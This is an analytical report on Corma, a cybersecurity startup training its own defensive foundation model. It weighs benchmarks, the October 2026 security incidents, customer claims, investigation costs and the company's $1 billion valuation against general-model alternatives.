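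Customers also keep different logs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *APTInvestBench*, using 370 cases based on 56 reconstructed attacks. When the agents had only the logs from individual computers instead of the full set, their coverage of the attackers' actions fell by 1.6 percentage points. But their reports no longer gave enough evidence for 35.5% of the actions they had covered before, even though the remaining logs still contained that evidence. They must have covered nearly as many actions that they had previously missed. A vendor could therefore truthfully report a stable average while a particular customer lost coverage of the action it most needed to see.

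The obvious remedy is to vary the training networks, their tools and which logs are missing as widely as possible. Corma's simulated networks contain dozens of security tools, which is a good start. A convincing test would use a real network whose software, staff habits and log settings were unlike any in training.

### Dreadnode's answer key

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Jayson Grace and Martin Wendiggensen of Dreadnode, an AI security company, presented a more precise way to score defenders. Grace had spent four years building and running a team at Meta that carried out attacks and checked whether the company's defences detected them. Each exercise took engineers several weeks. AI agents could run the attacks continuously, but an agent chooses its own route, so nobody can list in advance what the defenders should find.

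Dreadnode's solution was to use the attacker's actions as the answer key. A team of AI agents attacks a simulated network, and ordinary software checks the agents' claims against the output of their tools. If an agent claims without evidence to have taken over an administrator's account, the system ignores the claim. After the attack, software uses the verified actions and the state of the network to create the answer key for scoring the defenders. The key can therefore include an attack route that no person had anticipated.

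The network contained several linked groups of computers and accounts, and a generator changed the names and passwords so that a model couldn't rely on published walkthroughs. One agent coordinated seven specialist attackers, and another coordinated four defenders, which could read logs and alerts but couldn't change anything. The defenders also had limits on time, tokens and searches.

The first defending team failed almost immediately. Two or three broad searches could return 200,000 tokens, more than the model could handle. The model sometimes took two or three minutes to reason about a result, and by then the attacker had moved on. It also tended to stop after finding one compromised account.

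To improve the team, Dreadnode recorded complete attacks and replayed their logs at the original speed. Every version of the defender could then face the same attack, so a higher score couldn't come from an easier opponent. After each set of runs, the defender received its score, identified its mistakes, and rewrote its own prompts and tool code. The next table shows the results of six such rounds. The held-out attacks differed substantially from those used for practice.

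| Measure | Practice attacks | Held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Overall investigation score | 55% → 75% | 54% → 72% |
| Order of events | 17% → 72% | 20% → 68% |
| Attack techniques covered | 42% → 58% | 25% → 62% |
| Signs of compromise identified | 65% → 73% | 45% → 65% |

The largest improvement came from a change to the prompts that had a reasoning model predict the attacker's next move at every step, which helped the system keep up and put events in the right order. The system also rewrote the tool that extracts information from Windows logs eight times to remove unneeded material. The average cost of an investigation fell by about a quarter from $2.13, partly because the system learned when to stop.

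An overall gain of 18 percentage points on unfamiliar attacks, from changes only to prompts and code, strongly supports working on the harness first. It also means that a fair test must compare a specialised model with a general model that has a well-tuned harness. Otherwise the specialised model may get credit for an improvement that better searches would have provided at almost no cost.

Dreadnode did not compare its improved system with a specially trained model, so the experiment doesn't show that training is unnecessary. A specialised model in the same harness might have scored higher. The held-out attacks also came from the same simulated setting as the others. The overall score combines several measures, so 72% doesn't mean that the defenders caught 72% of intruders.

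Dreadnode's system could help train a defensive model. Its lab can generate about 240,000 different attack sequences, including failed attacks, and its automatic scoring sheets could serve as rewards. These would be far more informative than a reward based only on whether a breach occurred, because they give partial credit for identifying the right account, evidence or order of events. Training would still need separate penalties for false alarms and disruption, especially if the model could act as well as read.

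A demonstration also showed a limit that neither training nor software can remove. The attackers obtained four passwords or other credentials. The defenders saw activity connected with two of them but mistook it for ordinary file access and a service starting. They noticed the request that led to a third, but the attackers cracked the password on their own computer, which left no trace in the victim's logs.

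The winners of a 2026 contest run by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, were also what it called "harnesses" rather than models. Each combined a leading general model with software that made the model prove its findings. But every entrant had to build on the same open-source software, which made this kind of solution more likely.

### What specialised training has achieved

Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning is one of the best-documented specialised models. The next table compares some of its scores with those of an ordinary Llama of the same size, a Trend Micro model also built on Llama 3.1 8B, and two larger general models. All figures are five-run averages from Yang and colleagues.

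| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Trend Micro Primus 8B | Foundation-Sec Reasoning 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a software flaw to its type | 53.1% | 66.5% | 75.3% | 68.4% | 72.8% |
| The same task with recent flaws | 47.3% | 55.0% | 70.4% | 60.7% | 70.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions on threats | 60.7% | 60.4% | 69.1% | 69.2% | 81.9% |
| Identify attack techniques in a text | 13.2% | 5.8% | 49.1% | 51.9% | 57.8% |
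| Questions needing several steps of reasoning | 33.5% | 34.8% | 41.1% | 50.7% | 64.3% |

Cisco's training clearly helped its model match flaws to types. The model, which can run on one chip, narrowly beat GPT-5 on the older flaws and effectively tied with it on the recent ones. The training also narrowed or closed much of the gap with a Llama model nearly nine times as large. But Cisco's model was 23 percentage points behind GPT-5 on the questions that needed several steps of reasoning, and an investigation has many such steps.

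The specialised model did worse than ordinary Llama on two of the ten security tests, both general knowledge quizzes. It kept most of its other abilities, though it became slightly worse at coding and mathematics and much better at answering questions using several documents.

The ten tests covered security knowledge, written threat reports and software flaws, but not searching telemetry. Cisco's best results were in classifying flaws in code, which is close to work Corma leaves out of its definition of defence. The results show that a small specialised model can match a large general one on a narrow task, but they give little reason to expect the same in threat hunting. The comparison also used GPT-5, which is well over a year old, and included no current model such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

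Trend Micro's Primus, from 2025, is an earlier example. Continued pretraining raised its combined benchmark score by 15.88 percentage points over ordinary Llama, according to Mayoral-Vilches. In Cisco's tests, a version with further training improved clearly at classifying flaws, but it beat ordinary Llama on only four of the ten tests and tied on another. Cisco is a competitor, and its tests required answers in a strict format, which may have hurt some models. Even so, the gap between the two reports is a good reason to distrust a combined score from a model's own developer.

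Trend Micro also released Trend Cybertron, an open 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, with one specialised agent. In its announcement, the company stressed its threat intelligence from more than 250 million sensors and promised a 70-billion-parameter version, according to ITWeb's *Trend Micro spills 'secret sauce' of its open source AI model*. The sensor data is probably a more lasting advantage than the model, because competitors can also build on Llama 3.1 but can't get the data from Trend Micro's customers.

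More recent work suggests that specialised training helps most with repetitive jobs that have known answers. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a small model trained on an organisation's own labelled alerts wrongly dismissed fewer real attacks than a general model, and was cheaper and faster, as long as the attacks resembled ones in that history. This is probably the closest published support for Corma's approach, because it involves telemetry and a fairly recent general model. It also suggests that the useful data may belong to the customer, and a rival with access to the same alerts could train a similar model.

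Narrow training can work well on an even smaller model when success is easy to check. Developers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to gain administrator rights on Linux computers, using 1,000 worked examples and then reinforcement learning in automatically generated environments. It succeeded 95.8% of the time on 12 unfamiliar scenarios, within 1.7 percentage points of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Mayoral-Vilches. A computer can immediately check whether this kind of attack worked, but training a defensive model the same way would first require something like Dreadnode's answer key.

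The trials with Microsoft Defender also used both a specialised model, from Cisco, and a general one, Claude. In six of the eight trials, the agents settled on the same three protections. Claude found them more directly, while the Cisco model's choices varied more. But Prinos and Brush were testing their method, not ranking the models, and Defender's own behaviour varied too much for the results to support a ranking.

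Specialised models have lost their lead to general-purpose ones before. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. It beat models of similar size on financial tasks. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a general-purpose model, two weeks earlier, and when researchers compared the two later that year, GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tests.

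Bloomberg's experience is a warning about pretraining, but those tests used news, company reports and similar text, which a general model could already read well. Corma's prospects are better if private telemetry is as unfamiliar to general models as the company claims, and worse if most of the difficulty lies in reasoning about the evidence, because each new general model is likely to improve at that anyway.

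## What the October 2026 security emergencies show

When Corma announced its Series A in November, it wrote that it had launched in August with a warning about AI attackers, which had since "played out in public". PYMNTS reported that this referred to Black October. According to Dina, Pluda said the month had made it impossible to ignore that cybersecurity was now "a battle of intelligence against intelligence".

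Corma's account of the warning grew stronger between August and November. In its August release, Corma said only that AI's defensive capabilities "continue to fall short of protecting organizations". In November, the company recalled saying that they were "barely moving". Almost any serious break-in would support the August claim, but the November claim would hold only if AI had driven successful attacks and had done little for defenders.

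Black October is a loose label for a set of newly announced security flaws, data thefts and a badly made set of keys. It spread through online forums, including a Reddit thread with more than 1,300 upvotes, according to The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026). Nobody has shown that the events were connected, as the Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak's *Black October* pointed out at the time.

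### Eight days in October

The worst of the emergencies fell between 16 and 23 October. On the 16th, a researcher published a write-up of four linked flaws in Plex Media Server, which people mostly run at home to stream their own films and music. Plex had released a fix in early August, but many owners had not installed it. Within about a day of the write-up, attackers were using the flaws to install cryptocurrency miners, according to a review of the month by the security company Hacktron.

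On the 17th, a researcher reported that eight keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, were so weak that anyone could work them out. A certificate authority vouches for the identity of websites, so a criminal with one of these keys could have impersonated almost any site. Chrome blocked the keys within two hours and Mozilla within three, according to the technology site Hackaday.

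The same day, an Amazon honeypot, a decoy system meant to attract attackers, recorded an attempt to exploit two flaws in PHP that nobody had yet announced. About 70% of websites whose server language is known use PHP. The flaws, later called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in, and they affected versions going back more than a decade.

The PHP developers planned to publish a fix on the 21st. On the 20th, a user of the Hacker News forum leaked some of the details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. According to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), the details got out when the software supplier Chainguard allegedly published packages containing the fixes a few hours early. Both may have happened. French public bodies, the Dutch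 National Cyber Security Centre and many others took their websites offline while they waited for the patch.

It came out on the 21st, along with two more urgent fixes. One was for Brotli, Google's data compression software, which is built into Node.js, a program many companies use to run web services. The other was for GitLab, where developers store and build their code. Both flaws could let an outsider run code on an affected server. That day attackers also put a malicious version of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to language models, in the official download channels, where it stayed for about two hours. It stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it, according to the consultancy Ankura (2026).

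On the 23rd, the PHP developers warned of another possible flaw, which affected only unusual configurations. The first PHP2Shell attacks that investigators later confirmed as successful also began that day.

### Flaws, attempts and break-ins

Early reports often didn't distinguish between these. The next table shows the situation at the end of October, based mostly on Hacktron's review. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps an official list of flaws for which it has evidence that attackers are exploiting them, but the list doesn't name victims.

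| Event | Fix or containment | Attempts | Confirmed break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | From 17 October; on CISA's list from the 26th | 24 firewalls and one internal server |
| Brotli | 21 October | On CISA's list from 27 October | Few public details |
| Plex | Early August | From 17 October; on CISA's list from the 20th | Plex confirmed exploitation, but nobody has published a count |
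| GitLab, new flaw | 21 October | None reported | None reported |
| GitLab, earlier flaw | 12 October | Several, including one against Alpine Linux | None confirmed |
| LiteLLM | About two hours after release on 21 October | Not applicable | Attackers misused three engineers' accounts; no count of affected users |
| eMudhra keys | Browsers blocked them on 17 October | None reported | None reported |

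The PHP row has by far the largest gap between attempts and break-ins. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the official announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and then millions. But one attacker can make a huge number of attempts with a scanner, and Cisco's researchers saw mostly scanning. Two companies withdrew reports of successful attacks. Sophos decided on 22 October that it had seen only scans and failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, retracted its claim that attackers had used the flaws to breach a European government, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026).

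The confirmed break-ins came from a single campaign. Chinese attackers combined PHP2Shell with an older Linux flaw to take over Palo Alto firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, according to the security company Dream. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Within hours of taking one of them, the attackers had moved into the internal network and started attacking the system that manages its user accounts, Dream said (TechRadar, *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*, 2026). Unit 42 independently verified the attackers' tools and results.

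The true number is probably higher. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, said that confirmed compromises usually surface weeks or months later, once investigators have finished (quoted in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*). Still, an attack that worked against one server often failed against the next, because each setup arranges its memory differently. The Brotli flaw was also difficult to exploit. The security company ELLIO captured one real attempt and replayed it 50 times in a laboratory, and the last step failed every time. If the exploit worked even 6% of the time on that setup, the chance of it failing all 50 times would be only about 5%.

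Defenders caused much of the visible disruption that week. Infobae's *Amazon detectó intentos de explotación de PHP2Shell días antes* (2026) reports that the Netherlands, Belgium and France voluntarily suspended some official services, and that Japan advised switching off web pages in extreme cases. Nintendo also suspended services. These precautions may have been sensible, but they took services away from the public, as a successful attack might have.

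### The part AI played

AI's clearest contribution was helping defenders find the PHP flaws. The security company Calif found one with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, through an OpenAI programme that looks for flaws in open-source software. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, says Wiz used in-house models. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but had never made one work.

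This is good evidence for the labs' view that general models already help defenders. But Hackaday reported that Ryan Austin, the Calif researcher, guided the model using his knowledge of PHP's twenty-year history of similar bugs. A less experienced person with the same model might have found nothing.

The PHP flaws were also a small share of those being found. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its regular October update, up from nearly 1,000 in September. Attackers were already using only one of the October flaws. Microsoft credited the volume to bug hunting with language models, so AI was clearly not "barely moving" in this part of defence.

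Once a flaw is found, defenders also have to fix it before attackers can use it. Calif and Wiz found the PHP flaws in August, and the repair took about two months, with volunteers doing much of the work. Somebody outside the group had an exploit by 17 October. Amazon could not establish how that person got it, or whether it would have worked on a real website. It may have leaked, or a third team could have found the flaws with AI, as two teams had already done separately. Once the news was out, OpenAI's post about the discovery spread it well beyond security specialists, which Sundararajan thinks made the volunteers' job harder.

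Attackers also used AI. Hacktron found that the most advanced models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models it tested failed. Dream saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the firewall attackers' servers but had no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security said many of the exploits posted online were AI-written and didn't work reliably.

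The best evidence of AI-run attacks that month is separate from the famous flaws. From 3 October to 5 November, Amazon's decoys captured requests from AI agents that criminals were running on ARTEX, an open-source tool for automated security testing. The requests included the agents' working memory from real campaigns, according to Moses, who writes about Amazon's threat research. Microsoft also disclosed that a hacking group linked to China had used AI to target hundreds of organisations, Aaj Tak reported. Corma was right that AI attacks were a real and growing problem in October. But the emergencies the month is known for mostly show AI finding old mistakes, and attackers would not have needed AI in the eMudhra case.

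### The work that defenders had to do

Corma defines defence as everything outside code security, so whether October supports its case depends on what the emergencies required people to do.

| Defensive work | Where October called for it | Within Corma's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and writing patches | PHP, Brotli, GitLab, Plex | No |
| Locating affected systems and installing patches | PHP, Brotli, GitLab, Plex | Yes, though it involves little searching for intruders |
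| Replacing keys and passwords | eMudhra, LiteLLM, Alpine Linux | Yes, with the same reservation |
| Detecting intruders in telemetry | PHP, Plex, LiteLLM | Yes, and this is what Corma says general models do badly |

Installing patches was probably the largest job. Nearly a week after the PHP fix, Censys, which scans the internet, counted 32.5 million services that still reported a vulnerable version and 11.2 million that had updated. Some of the 32.5 million may have been safe, because suppliers can repair a program without changing its version number. Wiz found that the number of exposed machines with the flaws fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the organisations affected at the start still had at least one vulnerable machine, which may be all an attacker needs.

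Many of those organisations probably didn't know where all their copies were. Firewalls run PHP behind their control panels, and other programs contain Brotli without listing it. By 28 October the Dutch security centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the PHP flaws and was still investigating 354 of them. An AI agent with access to a company's systems could help find these hidden copies, which would count as defence under Corma's definition. But the work may not need a specialised model. Searchlight Cyber released a free scanner for the PHP flaws in the same week. Also, no model can install a patch that the supplier hasn't released, and Palo Alto had not yet released one for its firewalls when Help Net Security reported on them.

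Even careful people got the patching wrong. Alpine Linux, a volunteer project whose operating system runs on many servers, installed GitLab version 19.3.4 by mistake when it needed 19.3.5. Attackers targeted its server on 20 and 21 October. The project then moved to 19.3.6, but that didn't fix the vulnerability either, because GitLab had put part of the fix only in its own packages and Alpine used a different one. Alpine found no evidence that the attackers had got in but could not rule it out, so it rebuilt the server, reset every password and replaced the secret keys. Better detection might have saved some of that work, if the logs held enough evidence to show whether the attackers had got in.

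Replacing keys was a smaller task for most organisations. Browser makers dealt with the eMudhra keys for their users, though other software needed its own updates. But anyone who had installed the malicious version of LiteLLM had to replace every password and key it could have reached, then search the logs for signs that somebody had used those credentials.

That search is the kind of work Corma has in mind, and the PHP flaw required it too. Because somebody had an exploit on 17 October, a company that installed the patch on the 21st could not assume it was safe. Amazon advised investigators to look back at least to the 17th for changed files and unexpected programs. A company that kept its logs for only 14 days would have started losing the relevant records at the end of the month. Ankura warned that an attack could leave no trace in a website's ordinary application logs, so an investigator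 might need records from the server itself or the network.

Two less famous cases from the same week's news fit Corma's argument better than PHP does. Attackers used a stolen credential belonging to a ConnectWise backup program to break into other organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts. Other attackers repeatedly altered files on the servers of AOMEI, a maker of backup software, between April and July to send customers a backdoor. They restored the originals after five to ten minutes each time. In both cases defenders had to notice unusual behaviour by something they had reason to trust, as with the payroll clerk's account.

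The firewall break-ins also partly support Corma's case. The attackers needed less than 15 minutes to get lasting control of a firewall, which gives a human team little time to respond. But they got in through a control panel that Dream said should never have been open to the internet, and closing it would have prevented the attack without any AI. Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, gave similar advice on 22 October, urging security chiefs to ask their boards for help "not for ai, for the basics". His advice is more persuasive because his employer would profit from the opposite advice.

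The October emergencies therefore give defenders good reason to want faster detection. They don't show whether defenders should buy a specialised model for it, because nobody has reported comparing Corma's model, a general model and ordinary tools on the same attacks from that week.

### Corma's customers that week

Corma could have supplied part of that comparison. Its blog post said that some of the world's leading enterprises already had its agents working alongside their security teams when the incidents happened. 杨 (2026), in *网络防御 AI 企业 Corma 拿下 1.25 亿美元 A 轮融资*, reported the same for the Chinese technology site DoNews and added that the agents had done better on many tasks than the teams first expected.

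Neither account names a customer or gives a measured result from October, and the reports by Dina and Globes don't either. Sequoia Capital's anonymous customer stories date from before October. Security teams often have good reasons to keep an attack private, so the missing details don't mean the agents failed.

The absence of break-ins among Corma's customers would be little evidence that its agents worked. Suppose it had 20 customers and one in every 1,000 comparable organisations was breached that week. Even if the agents did nothing, there would be a 98% chance that none of the 20 was breached. Better evidence would be how long the agents took to find every copy of PHP on a customer's network, or whether they spotted an attack before the customer's other tools did. Corma could publish either without naming the customer.

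## Customers, costs and the $1 billion valuation

Corma published its main customer results on 10 August, about six weeks after organisations began using its agents. In its launch release, Corma said early deployments had cut threat response times by more than 94%, widened security coverage 15-fold, and uncovered multi-stage attacks that would otherwise have gone undetected. It did not say how many customers or incidents any of these claims were based on.

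### The results Corma reports

A 94% cut would turn five hours into 18 minutes, or half an hour into just under two minutes. Corma hasn't said how long its customers took before the cut, so they may have been slow to begin with. It also hasn't said when it starts timing. Counting from the alert gives a much shorter time than counting from the break-in, which may have happened weeks earlier.

An average can also fall steeply without any improvement in the serious cases. Suppose a team spends an hour on each of 100 alerts. An agent then closes the 96 easy ones in a minute each and passes the other 4 to the analysts, who still need an hour each. The average falls 94%, to 3.4 minutes, but the company responds no faster to the 4 alerts that probably matter most.

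Companies that use general models report similar cuts. eSentire went from five hours to seven minutes with Claude, a 98% cut, according to Anthropic. Elastic, which makes search and security software, says its own security team cut a 30-minute investigation to under 3 minutes. Jewitt's *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC* reports that almost all of the team's agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are vendors' figures too, and they may measure different things. But even if Corma's 94% is accurate, it gives customers no particular reason to prefer a specialised model.

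The 15-fold increase is harder to interpret because Corma hasn't defined coverage, which could mean the share of incidents that somebody investigates. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports from Microsoft's internal data that organisations see up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51% of them. A company that resolves 49% of its incidents can only roughly double that share. Any percentage that rose 15-fold must have started below 7%, so Corma's customers were probably doing very little of whatever Corma measured.

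The intrusion that went unnoticed for 52 days is more relevant to Corma's case. According to Sequoia Capital, an agent found, contained and removed the attacker within its first hour at a customer whose own team had missed the campaign. This is threat hunting, which general models have done worst at in published tests. But it is one success from an unknown number of deployments. Sequoia doesn't explain how anyone dated the break-in, whether an outside investigator confirmed it, or how many false alarms the agent raised in that hour. A fresh search with a different tool might also have found the attacker.

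### What a sound trial would measure

A customer could test Corma's agents against a general model in a good harness and its existing team by giving all three the same live alerts and logs. At first the agents would only recommend actions, so their mistakes would do no damage. The trial should last at least a few months, because normal activity changes on a payroll system at the end of a month and on a shop's network before Christmas.

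Real intrusions are too rare in that time to measure the share that each system catches, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed. A red team would have to plant attacks on dates that the defenders didn't know. The customer would then count how many each system found, how many false alarms it raised per day, and how long it took to contain the real attacks. The customer should report the slowest containment times as well as the typical ones.

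Speed alone is a misleading measure, because an agent that immediately locks everyone out will score very well. Barnes (2026) warns in *OpenSec* that existing tests often check whether an agent acted but not whether the action was correct. *OpenSec* measures the time to the first containment action, the share of actions backed by evidence, and the extent of the disruption.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a way to score that disruption. Each computer is rated from 1 to 5 for how important it is to keep available. A defender loses that many points for each time step it keeps the computer's application shut down, and half as many if it only restricts the computer's network connections. An agent that wrongly shut down a hospital's booking server, rated 5, for 12 steps would lose 60 points, or 30 if it only restricted the server's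 connections. A real customer could measure the loss in dollars, and should also count the staff time needed to reverse the mistake.

Microsoft has shown that a vendor can publish much of this without naming customers. Freitas and Gharib's agent looks for malicious activity that existing alerts have missed. Customers in 208 organisations graded 1,088 of its alerts over 120 days and judged 80.1% of them correct, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. To estimate recall, Microsoft's experts took ten complex incidents, hid the alerts for one phase of each attack, and checked whether the agent could recover the missing activity. With GPT-5.4, it recovered about two-thirds. The published details also let readers see the limits of these results, since ten incidents is a small sample and customers graded only some of the alerts.

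### Revenue, servers and the waiting list

Corma hasn't published its revenue. The English report in Globes puts its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscriptions, "in the tens of millions of dollars". The Hebrew report's wording is closer to "just a few tens of millions", which suggests the lower end of that range. Neither report names the source of the estimate.

Reaching even $20 million would be very fast growth for such a young company. But ARR is a poor guide to whether customers will stay. If a bank signs a $1 million annual contract in November, the full $1 million counts towards ARR immediately, even though the bank could leave a year later. Customers who signed for a year in June won't reach their first renewal until the middle of 2027.

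The cost of Corma's 24-fold growth in server capacity depends on how much it had to begin with. If it went from 8 AI chips to 192, renting them at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost roughly $3 million to $5 million a year. If it went from 100 to 2,400, the annual cost would be $42 million to $63 million, probably more than the company's revenue. The growth suggests that customers are using the agents heavily or that Corma expects them to.

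The waiting list is also a sign of demand, though a weak one. In the blog post quoted by PYMNTS, Corma didn't say how many organisations were on it or whether any had signed a contract. Corma could have made the same announcement if the list were short and it had very few spare servers.

### The growth behind the price

A $1 billion valuation would be 50 times ARR if ARR were an illustrative $20 million, or 20 times if it were $50 million. If buyers in five years would pay 10 times ARR for a more mature company, Corma would need $100 million of ARR to keep its present value and $300 million to be worth $3 billion. Tripling in five years is a return of about 25% a year, which is not excessive for an investment this risky.

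| ARR now (illustration) | Valuation divided by ARR | Yearly growth needed to stay at $1 billion | Yearly growth needed to reach $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50 | 38% | 72% |
| $50 million | 20 | 15% | 43% |

Young software companies sometimes grow by 72% a year, but keeping that pace for five years is much harder. The investors would need even more growth if Corma issued new shares in later rounds, because their stake would shrink.

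Other Israeli security companies have sold shares at very different multiples. Cyera, which protects company data, reached a valuation of $9 billion in January, according to Fortune (2026). Its last disclosed ARR, from about seven months earlier, was just over $100 million, so the multiple was at most 90 and probably well below that. Dream, whose investigators reported the October firewall attacks, was valued at $1.1 billion in February 2025 after 2024 sales of more than $130 million, according to PYMNTS's *Dream Raises $100 Million for AI-Powered Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. That is about 8 times sales. Corma's multiple is high compared with Dream's, but investors have paid such multiples before.

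### What an investigation costs

A company that sells AI agents has to pay for computing every time they run, so investors value its revenue less than that of an ordinary software company with tiny running costs. Dreadnode's automated defenders initially cost an average of about $2.13 per investigation. At 10,000 investigations a day, that comes to about $7.8 million a year.

Most companies would have far fewer than 10,000 incidents a day. At Microsoft's upper figure of 232 a day, the yearly cost is about $180,000. It would take about 43 such companies to reach 10,000 a day, so that volume better illustrates the vendor's bill than one customer's.

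Other published costs are close to Dreadnode's. Freitas and Gharib report a median of $2.04 per investigation, although one in twenty cost at least $7.82. RunReveal, a security software company, says an investigation with Claude Sonnet usually costs $1 to $3. These figures mostly cover the model's tokens and leave out some or all of the cost of storing and searching the logs.

The next table starts from an illustrative case in which the whole investigation costs a fifth as much with Corma's model as with the general model. It then shows what happens as the harness improves and general models get cheaper.

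| Yearly cost of 10,000 investigations a day | General model | Specialised model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| At Dreadnode's initial cost | $7.77 million | $1.55 million | $6.22 million |
| A better harness cuts both by a quarter | $5.83 million | $1.17 million | $4.66 million |
| The general model's price then halves | $2.92 million | $1.17 million | $1.75 million |
| The general model's price falls by 80% instead | $1.17 million | $1.17 million | None |

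The saving also has to cover the cost of the specialised model. If training, testing and updating it costs $10 million a year, Corma would need about 16,000 investigations a day to break even at the prices in the first row, or around 70 companies with 232 incidents each. At the prices in the third row, it would need about 57,000 a day, from nearly 250 companies. Corma's own costs could also fall if chips got cheaper or it found a more efficient model, which would make its advantage last longer.

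Improving the harness can save as much as changing the model. Jewitt compared two ways of using the same Claude model on an alert from a Windows computer. A single agent that chose among 14 sets of instructions cost $3.42, while a fixed workflow of specialised agents cost $0.69. In a related test on only four Mac alerts, the single agent spent more than half of its model calls deciding what to do next. Those extra calls plausibly explain the higher cost, because each one makes the model process the growing conversation again.

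Smaller models don't always save money. In the Splunk exercise run by Kassianik and colleagues, the small GPT-5.6 Luna cost $29.66, while Claude Opus 4.8 cost $28.80. Luna made three times as many tool calls and scored lower. Falling token prices may not help customers much if models use more tokens. D3 Security, another vendor, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the output of reasoning models is growing about fivefold a year.

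Corma's cost advantage could be far more important for threat hunting, where a model may have to read huge numbers of ordinary records. Simbian's hunts with Opus 4.6 cost about $18 for roughly 100,000 records. At that rate, a company that produced a billion records a day would pay about $66 million a year for the model to search them all. With a model at a fifth of the price, the search would still cost about $13 million a year, which few customers would pay.

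A much larger discount may be possible. According to NVIDIA, which helped build Blue Solano, CrowdStrike, one of the largest security companies, says this specialised defensive model was 13% more accurate than the leading general model it tested, at 97% lower cost. Another NVIDIA post puts the saving at 99%, though the two posts may use different comparisons. A 97% saving would reduce the cost of the $66 million search to about $2 million, and a 99% saving would reduce it to about $660,000.

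A customer can also save money by having the model read only suspicious activity. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) describes a system in which a separate detector flags activity and passes it to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model. A full day's investigation cost $0.67 on one set of recorded logs and $1.31 on another. For most customers, a filter like this would probably save more than switching to any other model, as long as the detector doesn't discard the intruder's records.

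### Training a model on $185 million

Corma's total funding is too small to train a model that competes with the largest general ones. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most demanding models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that continued, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, according to Epoch AI. Costs have grown somewhat more slowly since. Poleg, using Epoch's data, writes in *The price of the frontier* that by July 2026 the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

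Those recent estimates cover hardware and energy but not staff. In Epoch's 2024 study, staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a model. At the same proportions, a training run that used $300 million of computing would cost about $420 million to $590 million in total. Corma has raised less than half of that. It has already spent some of the money, and the rest has to pay for running its customers' servers too.

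Corma's plan could still work, because small models are far cheaper to train. But Corma has to win on specialised data and training, because it can't match the labs' fast-growing budgets. Anthropic's spending on computing, for example, is increasing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

### Similar rounds

Investors have put comparable sums into several companies that sell AI agents for security.

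| Company | Round | What it mainly sells |
|---|---|---|
| Armadin | $189.9 million | AI security agents |
| 7AI | $130 million | AI agents for security teams |
| Corma | $125 million at $1 billion | AI agents on a foundation model it says it trains itself |
| Kai | $125 million | A platform of AI agents |
| Exaforce | $125 million at $725 million | AI agents for security operations |

De la Maza's *Kai Raises $125M for Autonomous AI Cybersecurity Platform* lists Evolution Equity Partners and N47 among Kai's investors. Armadin is the new company of Kevin Mandia, who founded the incident response firm Mandiant. UA.News' *Corma raises $125 million at a $1 billion valuation* lists Armadin among Corma's rivals, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

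Corma is the only one of these companies to centre its pitch on its own foundation model. The others mainly sell agents and the software around them, though their products may include smaller models they have trained. Corma raised the same amount as Exaforce at a 38% higher valuation. Its model may explain part of the difference, but so may faster growth or better-known investors.

### Whether such companies can outlast the labs

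The investors' case starts with the gap between what customers pay and what a model costs. D3 Security says vendors advertise AI investigation at $9 to $10 per alert, compared with its estimate of $20 to $45 for an analyst's time. A vendor that charges $9 and pays $2.13 for a general model keeps 76% of the price before other costs. With a model that costs a fifth as much, it would keep 95% and could cut its price sharply if competitors cut theirs.

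Investors can also argue that the labs sell a model, while a hospital needs somebody to connect it to dozens of tools and take responsibility for the results. Large companies can do this themselves, but it takes a lot of work, and few hospitals have the engineers for it. According to LimaCharlie, Databricks, which sells data software, built 17 agents for its own alerts, along with systems to control the agents' spending and check their verdicts.

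The best recent evidence that specialised training improves performance comes from one of Corma's competitors. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* reports that a specially trained model with 30 billion parameters sorted real threats from false alarms with 82.6% accuracy, while leading general models scored between about 55% and 71%. When CrowdStrike set the model so that 99% of its threat verdicts were right, it caught 53% of the real threats. CrowdStrike ran the test itself and used only alerts from Windows computers, but the gap is large, and the work involved telemetry.

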